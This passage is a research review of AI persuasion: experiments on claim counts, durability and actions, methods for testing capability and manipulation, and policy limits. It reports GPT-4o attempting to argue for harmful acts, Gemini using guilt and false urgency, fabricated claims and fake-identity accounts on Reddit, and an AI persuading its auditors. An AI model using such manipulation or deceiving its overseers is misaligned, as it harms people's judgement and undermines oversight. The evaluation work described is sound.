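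### Why would more claims persuade?

The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the handicapped one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasion. After the researchers controlled for the number of claims, AIs were not detectably more persuasive than humans. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75 per cent of the differences. Participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, since the share of false claims a partner made was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the partner had made things up.

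Each additional claim apparently adds less than the one before, since the researchers found the pattern on a logarithmic scale, where going from 12 to 24 claims counts as much as going from 24 to 48. If the number of claims explains the whole 4.2-point gap between the two versions of the AI, each doubling adds about 2.6 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues say their data fit three explanations. One is that each claim adds a little to the persuasive effect, as in Fishbein and Ajzen's sum. If Dana hears about the laboratory report, the new filters and the low rate of illness in town, each may make her view the tap water slightly more favourably.

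Alternatively, most claims may have no effect on a given person, and a longer list may just raise the chance that one of them does. Suppose each claim has a 5 per cent chance of swaying Dana. The chance that at least one sways her is 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46 with 12 claims and 1 − 0.95³⁷ = 0.85 with 37. The AI would be persuasive without knowing anything about her, which might help to explain why a file on each user added so little.

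People may also be treating the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, while hardly weighing the claims themselves, as in Chaiken's heuristic processing. That is a poor way to judge a language model's case, because the model could produce 37 claims for either side.

An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by changing what the extra claims contain. Adding twenty-five trivial claims should be persuasive if people only count claims, but much less so if they weigh each one. If most of the effect comes from one claim in the list, a short list should be nearly as persuasive as a long one when Dana can choose which topics to hear about.

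### Argument, or no time to argue back?

The AI's speed may also make it more persuasive, because a person who gets 300 words back in under a second may have no pause in which to think of objections. The test with the handicapped AI can't rule this out, because the researchers shortened its messages and slowed it down at the same time. Its partners read fewer claims, but they also had a minute and a half between messages to think.

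In Petty, Wells and Brock's experiment, distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so. If the AI likewise persuades people by leaving them no time to object, slowing it down should reduce its persuasiveness most when its arguments are weak, and might even increase it when they are strong. The fact-checking does not show how strong the AI's arguments were, because a false claim can be a strong argument to someone who doesn't know it is false.

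Some of the evidence suggests that the AI persuades people through the content of its messages. Limiting the AI lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their enjoyment and their sense of being understood by only 6 or 7. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words, although long messages take time to read regardless of their content. However, the AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more), which may be because they had fewer objections ready or because they had more to learn.

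The conviction that Liu and colleagues emphasised does not explain why the AI was more persuasive than experts. In the 2026 experiments, the AI hedged less than the humans did but also used fewer intensifying words, and its advantage remained after adjusting for such language.

People seem to be moved by what looks like argument, but the experiments don't show that they evaluate it. A test that varied the length and speed of messages separately would come closer to showing whether they do.

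### How long the effects last

In September 2026 the researchers contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated their attitudes 5 to 10 months after the conversation. Among them, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger.

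The remaining effect is small, but it suggests that the original change was not just politeness towards the researchers, which would be unlikely to last for months. It also suggests that the AI did not merely overwhelm people's ability to counterargue. The elaboration likelihood model holds that attitudes formed without much thought fade faster, so in that case the AI's effect should have shrunk more than the humans' effect did. Instead, 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5 per cent of the humans'. This evidence is weak, though, because the margin of error means that the true figure for humans could be anything from zero to about 25 per cent.

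Other studies, which covered shorter periods, found that the effects faded more slowly. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The conspiracy experiments found almost no loss after two months, perhaps because of the kind of belief involved. Someone who learns that the photograph behind her theory was faked has lost that evidence permanently, whereas a person whose support for a housing policy has risen 10 points will keep hearing arguments against it.

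### Changing minds and changing behaviour

A model can also persuade people to do something without changing their attitudes much, or change their attitudes without getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the experiments found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. Conversations dense with information were the most effective at changing attitudes but less effective at getting people to act.

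A model could increase the number of people who sign a petition without changing anyone's attitude towards it. Suppose that 60 people in 100 already support the petition, but only 20 of them would sign it unprompted. The model could double the number of signatures by getting half of the other 40 supporters to sign. Some people might also sign to end the conversation pleasantly, which would be compliance in Kelman's sense.

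In the last experiment of *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 1,272 people wrote a mock social media post about a conspiracy theory before and after talking to one of four newer models. When the model argued against the theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by only about 9 points, which was not statistically significant, even though both models raised belief by more than 20 points. People may hesitate to repeat in public something that could make them look foolish. Nobody posted anything, so the experiment measured only what people said they would do.

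The final experiment of the 2026 comparison used a better test, which was whether people would give away money. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, because that kind of information had been effective at prompting action before. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. It is also easier to give away a pound from a researcher than to donate one's own money by monthly direct debit.

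### What the laboratory supplies

All participants in the 2026 comparison had volunteered for online studies and received about £12 an hour. The policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, far longer than most people would give a stranger with a political message. The 2025 participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their pay but stayed for seven on average, so money was not their only reason for staying, though they had already set time aside for a survey.

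Outside a study, the number of people a persuader reaches may matter more than its effect on each of them. If a conversation shifted one voter in a hundred by 12.9 points, the average across all voters would change by 0.13 points, and most of that change would probably fade within a year. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

The setting also limited the human persuaders. They could communicate only by text, and because the researchers had disabled pasting to keep out AI-written answers, the persuaders couldn't use prepared material. Every human persuader was a stranger to the person they were trying to persuade. None of these experiments tested friends, and a friend who makes three claims about the tap water over dinner may influence Dana more than a model that makes 37.

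## How to test a persuasive language model

Most of these experiments measured how far a model could shift people's views when researchers told it to. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often it will try to persuade people (its propensity), and whether it does so by giving them reasons or by bypassing their judgement.

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. It might be able to talk Dana out of her doubts about the water but never try unless told to, or it might try repeatedly and fail. It might succeed by citing the laboratory's figures or by making her feel guilty for alarming her neighbours.

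The risk depends on both capability and propensity. A model that shifts people by 10 points when it tries to persuade them, but tries in only one conversation in a hundred, shifts the average user by 0.1 points. A model that shifts people by only 2 points but tries every time shifts the average user by 2 points.

### Can it persuade?

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini 3 Pro, tested the model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as winning their support for the policy. A comparison group read cards arguing for the same side. Everyone gave a rating before and after the conversation or cards, then had a chance to act on it, for example by giving up part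 of a bonus.

The model beat the cards most clearly on investments and least clearly on health, where people were less likely to strengthen an existing preference after talking to one version of the model than after reading the cards. The cards looked like reviews from a focus group and may have been unusually persuasive. A strong comparison like this can make a model look weak. The unrelated chat that Hackenburg and colleagues used as their control avoids this problem but doesn't show whether a leaflet would have worked just as well. A thorough test would include both an unrelated chat and written material.

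The results also differed between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model that seems safe in one country needs testing again elsewhere.

### Does it try?

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, count a model's attempts to persuade instead of its successes. They define a persuasion attempt as any text that apparently aims to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. In their test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, they instruct a model to persuade a user of one of 600 statements, which range from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and incitement to violence. A second model plays the user, who starts out disbelieving the statement. After each of three rounds, a third model judges whether the first model's latest message was an attempt.

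Every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics. GPT-4o also tried on 59 of 100 topics that almost anyone would consider harmful, such as human trafficking and mass murder. It refused every time the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts, so its safeguards against assisting a crime evidently did not cover persuading someone else to commit one. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones, but the difference in GPT-4o's responses is a good reason to test persuasion separately from direct assistance.

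The judge's ratings matched the majority of three human raters on 84 per cent of messages. It was much worse at grading how forcefully a model argued. When the researchers told GPT-4o how forcefully to argue on a 100-step scale, the judge picked the right step only about 2 per cent of the time. Tests of this kind should therefore count attempts to persuade without grading their strength.

Kowal and colleagues told the models to persuade, so their test doesn't show what a model does unasked. To find that out, researchers would have to give it ordinary tasks, such as explaining a laboratory report to Dana, and look for attempts to change her mind. The judge's errors would matter more in such a test because attempts would be rare. Suppose 10 replies in 1,000 are attempts, and the judge catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 59 replies, only 9 of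 them real attempts, so people would have to read everything it flags.

### By what means?

Akbulut and colleagues call influence manipulative when it works by circumventing or weakening a person's ability to reason. To measure this, they had a model search the replies about public policy for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
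- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

When the researchers told Gemini to use such cues, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained them. When the researchers gave it only a goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8 per cent of its replies still contained them.

More manipulation did not reliably make the model more persuasive. In most comparisons, the two versions of the model had about the same effect on what people believed and did. People tended to change less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, but this doesn't prove that the appeals backfired, since the model may have used them when someone was already resisting.

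A list of cues also misses a lot. A model could overwhelm Dana with 37 claims, a third of them false, without using any of the eight cues. It could also mislead her without them by choosing true facts that suggest a false conclusion, as GPT-4o did in the conspiracy experiments. Researchers should therefore also check the model's claims and record what it leaves out.

Researchers can also test people's judgement directly by having the model argue for true claims with some people and false claims with others. If people are weighing what they hear, the true claims should persuade them considerably more. That did not happen when GPT-4o was free to make things up about conspiracy theories.

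### One study from start to finish

Suppose tests show that old pipes are polluting the tap water in several towns, and researchers want to know what makes a model persuasive when it tells residents about the contamination. They could vary four things at once.

| What varies | One half | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Stated source | A public laboratory runs the model | A firm that replaces pipes runs it |
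| Claim density | About 12 checkable claims | About 36, in the same number of words |
| Apparent consensus | One agent gives all the arguments | Three agents share out the same arguments |
| Cost of changing | The water company would pay for new pipes | Residents would pay through a tax |

Each person gets one randomly chosen version of every row, which makes 16 combinations. A control group chats with the model about something unrelated. Splitting the same arguments among three agents, as Song and colleagues did, isolates the effect of the number of speakers. Changing who pays for the pipes tests for solution aversion.

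Claim density is the hardest of the four to control, because models follow instructions about quantity only loosely. Hackenburg and colleagues had this problem with message length and solved it by adjusting the instruction every day. The same method works for claims:

new target = (goal − p × average so far) / (1 − p)

where p is the share of the sample already collected. If the goal is 12 claims and the model has averaged 15 over the first 40 per cent of conversations, the next target is (12 − 0.4 × 15) / 0.6 = 10. The replies should also arrive after the same delay in both halves, so that nobody has more time to think of objections. One difference will remain, since a model that makes 12 claims has more words to spend explaining each.

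Participants rate their belief before and after the conversation, preferably by answering several questions, whose scores the researchers average. They also list their thoughts. Half the participants do this before the second rating and half after it, in case listing thoughts changes the rating. The researchers look at the number of thoughts as well as the balance between favourable and unfavourable ones. If 36 claims work by crowding out objections, people should list fewer unfavourable thoughts, but if the content persuades them, they should list more favourable ones.

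A program then extracts every checkable claim from the conversations and judges each one against evidence it finds on the web, and people check a sample of its judgments. To measure action, the researchers give everyone, including the control group, a £1 bonus and the chance to donate part of it to free water testing. Some months later, they ask for the ratings again.

### How many people?

With n people in each of two groups, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error of SD × √(2/n). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs the effect to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

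n = 2 × 2.8² × (SD / effect)² ≈ 16 × (SD / effect)².

If the SD is 25 points and the effect is 2 points, each group needs 16 × (25 / 2)² = 2,500 people.

Much of the spread in the final ratings comes from differences that existed before the conversation, and adjusting for the first rating can remove these. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the adjustment leaves 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the variance, and 2,500 × 0.36 = 900.

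| Effect (pp) | People per group | With a prior rating correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 36 |
| 4 | 625 | 225 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 900 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3,600 |

Varying four things at once requires no extra participants here, because each person counts in all four comparisons. The study needs 1,800 people for those comparisons and perhaps 900 more for the control group. However, it would need 7,200 people across the 16 combinations, four times the 1,800, to detect a 2-point difference between how much extra claims help a trusted source and how much they help a distrusted one.

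The follow-up needs a larger sample. About seven in ten of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants answered again months later, so researchers would need to start with about 3,900 people to get 2,700 follow-up answers. The correlation with the first rating will probably have weakened by then, and at a correlation of 0.6 each group would need 1,600 answers. Even then, the follow-up could show only whether the conversation as a whole had a lasting effect. If a 2-point advantage for extra claims shrank to 14 per cent of its original size, as the AI's overall effect did in that study, detecting it would take about 82,000 people per group.

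### Cheaper substitutes

Paying 3,900 people £12 an hour for half an hour costs about £23,000 before fees. Kowal and colleagues can run their test on a model in 10 to 30 minutes without exposing anyone to arguments for mass murder. Developers will therefore want to know how much of their testing needs human participants.

One test is to have people rate how persuasive a text is, but the raters aren't the people the text is meant to persuade, and the writer can't respond to their reasons. A model can rate the text instead, but Kowal and colleagues note that it has been difficult to get such ratings to match human judgements.

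Simulated users let researchers test a persuader over a whole conversation. They work reasonably well for counting how often a model tries to persuade, since that test measures the persuader's behaviour. In Kowal and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's attempt rate on harmful topics stayed between 56 and 74 per cent when a different model replaced the simulated user or the judge. But these counts may not carry over to people, because Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used more manipulative cues with simulated users than with real ones.

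Models are poor stand-ins for people when measuring whether persuasion succeeds, partly because models differ so much from one another. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hateful language, then argued for the wrong answer over four rounds, using messages that GPT-4o had written. They measured resistance as the percentage of questions on which the model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

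| Target model | Average resistance (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 49.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.5 |

The same messages succeeded on about 28 per cent of questions with one target and 96 per cent with another. A developer could therefore make a persuader look harmless or overwhelming by choosing its target. Using a larger target would not solve this, since the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen was persuaded more often than the 7-billion one. None of the six models was a leading one at the time, and the yes-or-no answers could not show smaller changes.

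Models may also respond to a treatment in the opposite way from people. Psychologists have found that people who repeatedly express an attitude tend to resist persuasion better. When Huang and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence with each answer, resistance fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. An evaluation that used models in place of people could therefore recommend a defence that works only on models, or reject one that would have helped people.

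It is still worth testing how easily models can be persuaded, because people increasingly let models act for them. If Dana's assistant chooses her water filter, a seller only has to persuade the assistant.

### Consent and debriefing

Paid volunteers know they are in a study, which may affect how they respond. Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided this problem by not telling participants they were being studied. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI-run accounts to post comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to commenters who change their view.

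*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that 17 per cent of the AI's comments earned a delta when the model saw only the user's post. The rate was 18 per cent when the model also had the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their past posts. It was 9 per cent for a version trained to match the forum's style and 3 per cent for human commenters.

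The study was more realistic than a paid survey, but it did not compare the AI with humans on equal terms. People on the forum chose which posts to answer, while the researchers chose posts that suited the AI. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because users or moderators had deleted the others. Users also award deltas publicly, and some may do so out of politeness.

The AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces a statement by the forum's moderators, who learned of the experiment only afterwards. The accounts had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. This was a serious deception, and it also weakened the experiment, because nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from the false identities.

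The researchers had ethics approval and read each comment before posting it. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible. But the moderators say the approved plan used arguments based on values, and the team switched to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again. The commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, though it considered the risks minimal and suppression of the results disproportionate. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university later said the results would remain unpublished.

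The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same subject using a downloaded copy of the forum. Using a copy deceives nobody, but it can't show whether anyone changes their mind. A better compromise would be to ask forum users for permission to send them AI-written replies over the next few months, without telling them which replies are AI-written, and to explain everything at the end.

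A consent form that reveals that a model is meant to persuade affects the results because it also forewarns participants. The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested substantially reduced attitude change. Giving every group the same form keeps comparisons between them fair, but the effects may still be smaller than they would be without a warning.

Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent but did not reveal whether a participant's partner was human. They also withheld most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use conversations labeled with their persuasive effects to train a more persuasive model. Akbulut and colleagues invented charities, funds and supplements, then explained the deception in a video and a text and required participants to pass a quiz on it.

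Researchers should ask people to rate their beliefs again after the debriefing, because people can pass a quiz on the explanation without their beliefs returning to where they were. A good debriefing removes the effect of the persuasion, so researchers can't measure how long that effect lasts once they have debriefed people. In the study of the pipes, the researchers can leave the main belief alone because it is true, and correct only the model's false claims and the story about who runs it. To test persuasion towards something false, researchers should use an invented subject, debrief people the same day and skip the follow-up.

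## How persuasive language models might be limited

If tests show that a model can shift people's views by 14 points in 15 minutes, its developer, the platforms that carry its messages or a government may want to restrict it. Each possible restriction affects a different part of how people change their minds, so the experiments give some idea of what each would achieve.

| Limit | What it acts on | Evidence that it reduces persuasion |
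|---|---|---|
| Saying that an AI is speaking | Source credibility | Weak and mixed |
| Requiring accurate claims | The evidence people receive | One experiment, for conspiracy theories |
| Capping length and speed | The number of claims, and time to object | One experiment, a cut of about 30% |
| Training against manipulation | The means a model uses | Weak, since manipulative cues added little |
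| Restricting personal data | Tailoring to the individual | Weak, since tailoring added little |
| Controls on linked accounts | Apparent consensus | A few small studies |
| Limiting repeated contact | The build-up of effects | None yet |
| Preparing the public | Counterarguing | Two experiments with warnings |

### Labels and accuracy checks

A label can protect Dana only if it makes her trust the message less, and telling people that an AI wrote a message has mostly not had that effect. But labels are easy to add, and they also help Dana recognise when she is talking to a chatbot rather than a neighbour, so that she can ask who runs it. A label that named the operator and the operator's aims would probably protect her more, because warnings about motive have reduced persuasion more clearly than labels about authorship. A dishonest campaign could still evade both kinds of label by having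 a volunteer paste in the model's words.

To enforce an accuracy requirement, a second model can check each reply before it is sent and delete the claims it judges false. Suppose a model makes 37 claims about the town's water, 30 of them true. If the checker deletes 80 per cent of the false claims and 5 per cent of the true ones, 28.5 true claims and 1.4 false ones remain on average. Accuracy rises from 81 to 95 per cent. But Dana still receives about 30 claims, so the model loses little influence. If each doubling of the number of claims adds 2.6 points, the loss is about 0.8 points.

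A requirement to be accurate should matter more when the truth doesn't support the model's conclusion. When GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, an instruction to use only accurate claims cut its persuasive effect by about two-thirds. But a program that checks one claim at a time will miss true facts chosen to mislead. A developer could have the program add the most important fact the model left out, but someone would have to decide which fact that is.

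People can't do this checking themselves during a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. They conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the models. Some of the models they tested were far less accurate than the human persuaders, but others were more accurate, so a stricter standard looks achievable. It would be hardest to apply to breaking news, where no reliable source exists yet, and to political disputes, where a company would be judging its customers' arguments.

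### Length, speed and repetition

Capping the length and speed of an AI's messages reduces the number of claims it makes and gives people time to object. Of the limits on persuasive power, this one has the best evidence. When an AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points from roughly 14, but it kept about 70 per cent.

An operator could recover the rest by holding longer conversations or contacting more people. The capped AI made about 12 claims in 6.4 replies, so it would reach 37 claims after about 20 replies, which would take half an hour at 92 seconds each. If each conversation has 70 per cent of its former effect, reaching 43 per cent more people restores the total. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that, across digital content, exposure usually varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure.

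The cap would also make models less useful. Someone who asks for a full explanation of a laboratory report doesn't want to wait a minute and a half for a 55-word answer. A developer could apply the cap only when a model argues for one side, but would then need a reliable way to tell arguing from explaining.

Limits on repeated contact would address the build-up of effects over time. Suppose each conversation adds 10 points, and 40 per cent of any effect remains after a month, roughly as in the 2025 experiments. With one conversation a month, the effect just after each conversation would settle at

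10 / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7 points,

and would fall to 6.7 before the next. With one a week, about 80 per cent would remain from one conversation to the next, and the effect would approach 50 points. That figure is surely too high, because later conversations will repeat earlier arguments and people who have already moved have less room to move further. But nobody has measured how much later conversations add, and the answer could matter more than the effect of any single conversation.

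A limit of this kind requires recognising the same person across services, which reduces privacy. It also needs exceptions, since a student may talk to a tutoring model every day without anyone trying to change her politics.

### Training, personal data and linked accounts

Developers can train models not to use guilt, false urgency and similar tactics. The evidence suggests that this would protect people's judgement more than it would reduce persuasion, because manipulative cues did not reliably make Gemini more persuasive. The training may also fail. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. In the main comparison, a company's own model judged the responses, so a shared blind spot could have raised the scores.

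Restricting personal data would stop a model from tailoring its case to Dana's age, politics or history. This would barely reduce the average effect of a conversation, since such information added only 0.4 points in the British experiments. The restriction may do more to stop persuaders from finding the people most likely to give in. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network that often targeted American men in their 40s who worked in medicine. The scammers started conversations by replying to the men's posts about golf, and used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages.

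A sensible rule would treat stored data differently from what a person volunteers in the conversation, because a model that couldn't use Dana's stated reasons for distrusting the water couldn't answer them. OpenAI has adopted a related rule in its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the version of 29 October 2026 forbids a model from slanting its answers, without the user's knowledge, to fit what it knows about them. A committed Democrat who asks about a Supreme Court decision should get both sides' arguments unless she explicitly asks for a partisan view.

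Controls on linked accounts are meant to stop one operator from creating the appearance of consensus. If a platform revealed that ten accounts share an operator, Dana could count them as one voice, and the platform wouldn't have to judge whether the water is safe. The link is hard to find, though, because a skilled operator varies the accounts' wording and posting times. Platforms could ask for proof that each account belongs to a different person, but some people have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a water company employee who reports a leak.

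Most of these limits depend on a company that controls the model or the platform, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's restrictions. Even the small model in the British experiments, which can run on a laptop, came close to the capped AI's effect once a second model chose its replies. Preparing the public doesn't require the persuader's cooperation. A short warning cut attitude change by between a quarter and a half, though warnings can also make people reject true claims.

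### Current rules

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. The ban applies to subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that used an invented deadline to talk Dana into spending her savings on a useless filter would probably break this rule. If a chatbot instead shifted her view of housing policy with a mixture of true and false claims, a regulator would struggle to show significant harm, so the ban probably wouldn't apply.

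The Act's disclosure duties apply from 2 August 2026. If a system talks to people, its provider must design it so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that an AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign that checks its AI-written leaflets before printing them could therefore leave out the disclosure.

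OpenAI and Google have treated persuasion differently in their plans for severe risks. An early version of OpenAI's plan tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

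OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, without saying which ones it failed. Persuasion is measurable, and a machine that outperforms expert debaters at almost no cost seems new. The last criterion is the most obvious obstacle, since the effects mostly fade and corrections often work. The decision is defensible under OpenAI's own criteria, but they suit sudden disasters and almost by definition exclude a slow distortion of public opinion, even if its effects were serious.

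OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for recording where content came from. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe said in Fortune (2025) that it was not yet clear how the change would affect politics. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI is revising the plan again, for cybersecurity reasons.

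OpenAI handles persuasion through other rules. It prohibits customers from using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and it investigates covert influence operations. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) also prohibit "demobilization activities", such as discouraging people from voting. The Model Spec of February 2025, which Zvi Mowshowitz outlines in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, prohibited models from facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ruled out using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. Including "scaled" matters because the experiments suggest that an untargeted message is nearly as persuasive as a targeted one.

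The latest Model Spec leaves these red lines unchanged, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Users and developers may still explicitly ask for a one-sided perspective, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

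Google, by contrast, added manipulation to its list of severe risks in September 2025. The 17 April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations, to the point where severe additional harm is reasonably likely. A model that reaches this threshold needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before public release. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

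Google recommends only moderate protection against theft for such a model because it expects that the harm would develop slowly and that society could defend itself. The first reason is plausible, but the second depends on defences such as labels and inoculation, which have had uneven results. Google also warns that some safeguards will do little for society unless other developers adopt similar ones. When a reporter asked what the company was doing to limit the danger, a representative of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, said that it was tracking the capability and had built new evaluations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). These steps help measure the danger, but Google would still have to decide how to respond to a bad result.

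Anthropic sets out rules for its Claude models in a document it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, it tells Claude to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Claude may write a one-sided essay on request, but by default it should treat political questions even-handedly. Anthropic considers it a warning sign if Claude would not want to disclose how it is trying to influence someone.

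### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Of these rules, Anthropic's is based on the means of persuasion, the AI Act's on the means together with the harm, and Google's mainly on the result. A rule based only on results can't distinguish a model that misleads a million people from one that teaches them something, except by whether harm followed.

One practical test, suggested by Anthropic's warning sign, is whether the influence would survive if the person knew how it worked. Another is whether the same method would work equally well for a false conclusion.

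| What the model does | Would it survive disclosure? | Would it work as well for a false conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Shows her laboratory figures she can check | Yes | No |
| Tells a true but very unusual story of a sick child | Partly | Yes |
| Invents a deadline for her decision | No | Yes |
| Has three accounts present one operator's opinion | No | Yes |
| Sends 37 claims faster than she can weigh them | Unclear | Often |

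The first row is persuasion, and the invented deadline and the three accounts are manipulation. The other two are harder to classify. An unusual story misleads Dana if she takes it as typical, but she may learn from it if the model's output includes how rare such cases are. The 37 claims may all be true and relevant, and Dana may have asked for them.

Experiments can apply both tests. For the first, researchers would explain the method to half of the participants beforehand and measure how much of the effect disappears. Orchinik and Rand gave participants a similar warning, and at least half of the attitude change remained. The part that disappeared was not necessarily due to manipulation, because a warned person may also reject a good argument.

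GPT-4o failed the second test when it was free to make things up about conspiracy theories, but came closer to passing when it had to use accurate claims.

Neither test settles every case. Whether a town should raise taxes to pay for a treatment plant has no true answer, so researchers can't call either side false. Ordinary advertising often fails both tests by using music and attractive actors that would sell a bad product as well as a good one, yet most countries allow it. A legislator would do better to ban specific, clear abuses, such as fake identities and invented deadlines, than to ban everything that fails a general test.

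### Should persuasive power itself be capped?

Some people think that banning deception would be enough. They argue that a person who changes her mind because of accurate reasons from an acknowledged source has no grounds for complaint, however skilled the persuader. They also point out that human advocates are allowed to be as convincing as they can, and that a rule that limited how well a model argues would also limit how well it explains. This position fits the AI Act, and honest developers could comply with such a ban without making their models worse.

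Supporters of a cap on persuasiveness reply that honest models would keep most of their persuasive power, and that someone will control it. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which influence could become concentrated. Rich companies, campaigns and states could afford the best systems and use them to replace the professional persuaders they now employ. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that supply the models could decide which positions their models will argue for. A rule requiring accuracy prevents neither of these. For example, a truthful model could still tilt the debate over the treatment plant by arguing for it but declining to argue against it.

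The obvious cap on a model's persuasiveness is the level of a skilled human. The coached debaters moved people by 9.7 points, so a model would have to stay below that in a standard test. But the first conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories had effects of 12 to 17 points, and a uniform cap would weaken them too. Test results would also depend on the topic, the country and the comparison group, so a developer could choose conditions in which its model persuades less. The cap also wouldn't limit how many people a model talks to.

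A narrower cap is easier to defend. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that an AI system with bad objectives could persuade the people who audit it. A company could require a system under audit to give short answers that its auditors can check, which would have little effect on anyone else. An election authority could limit automated political messages in the last weeks of a campaign, when a temporary change of opinion can affect the result and there is little time for corrections.

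Others worry more about losing the benefits of persuasive models. Besides correcting false beliefs, cheap persuasion could help groups that can't afford professionals. The canvassers in the 2026 comparison earned £140 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation about donations cost about £23 in wages. That rate was probably generous, but even a tenth of it would be a lot for a residents' group that wants to reach 5,000 households. A language model could hold the same conversations for very little.

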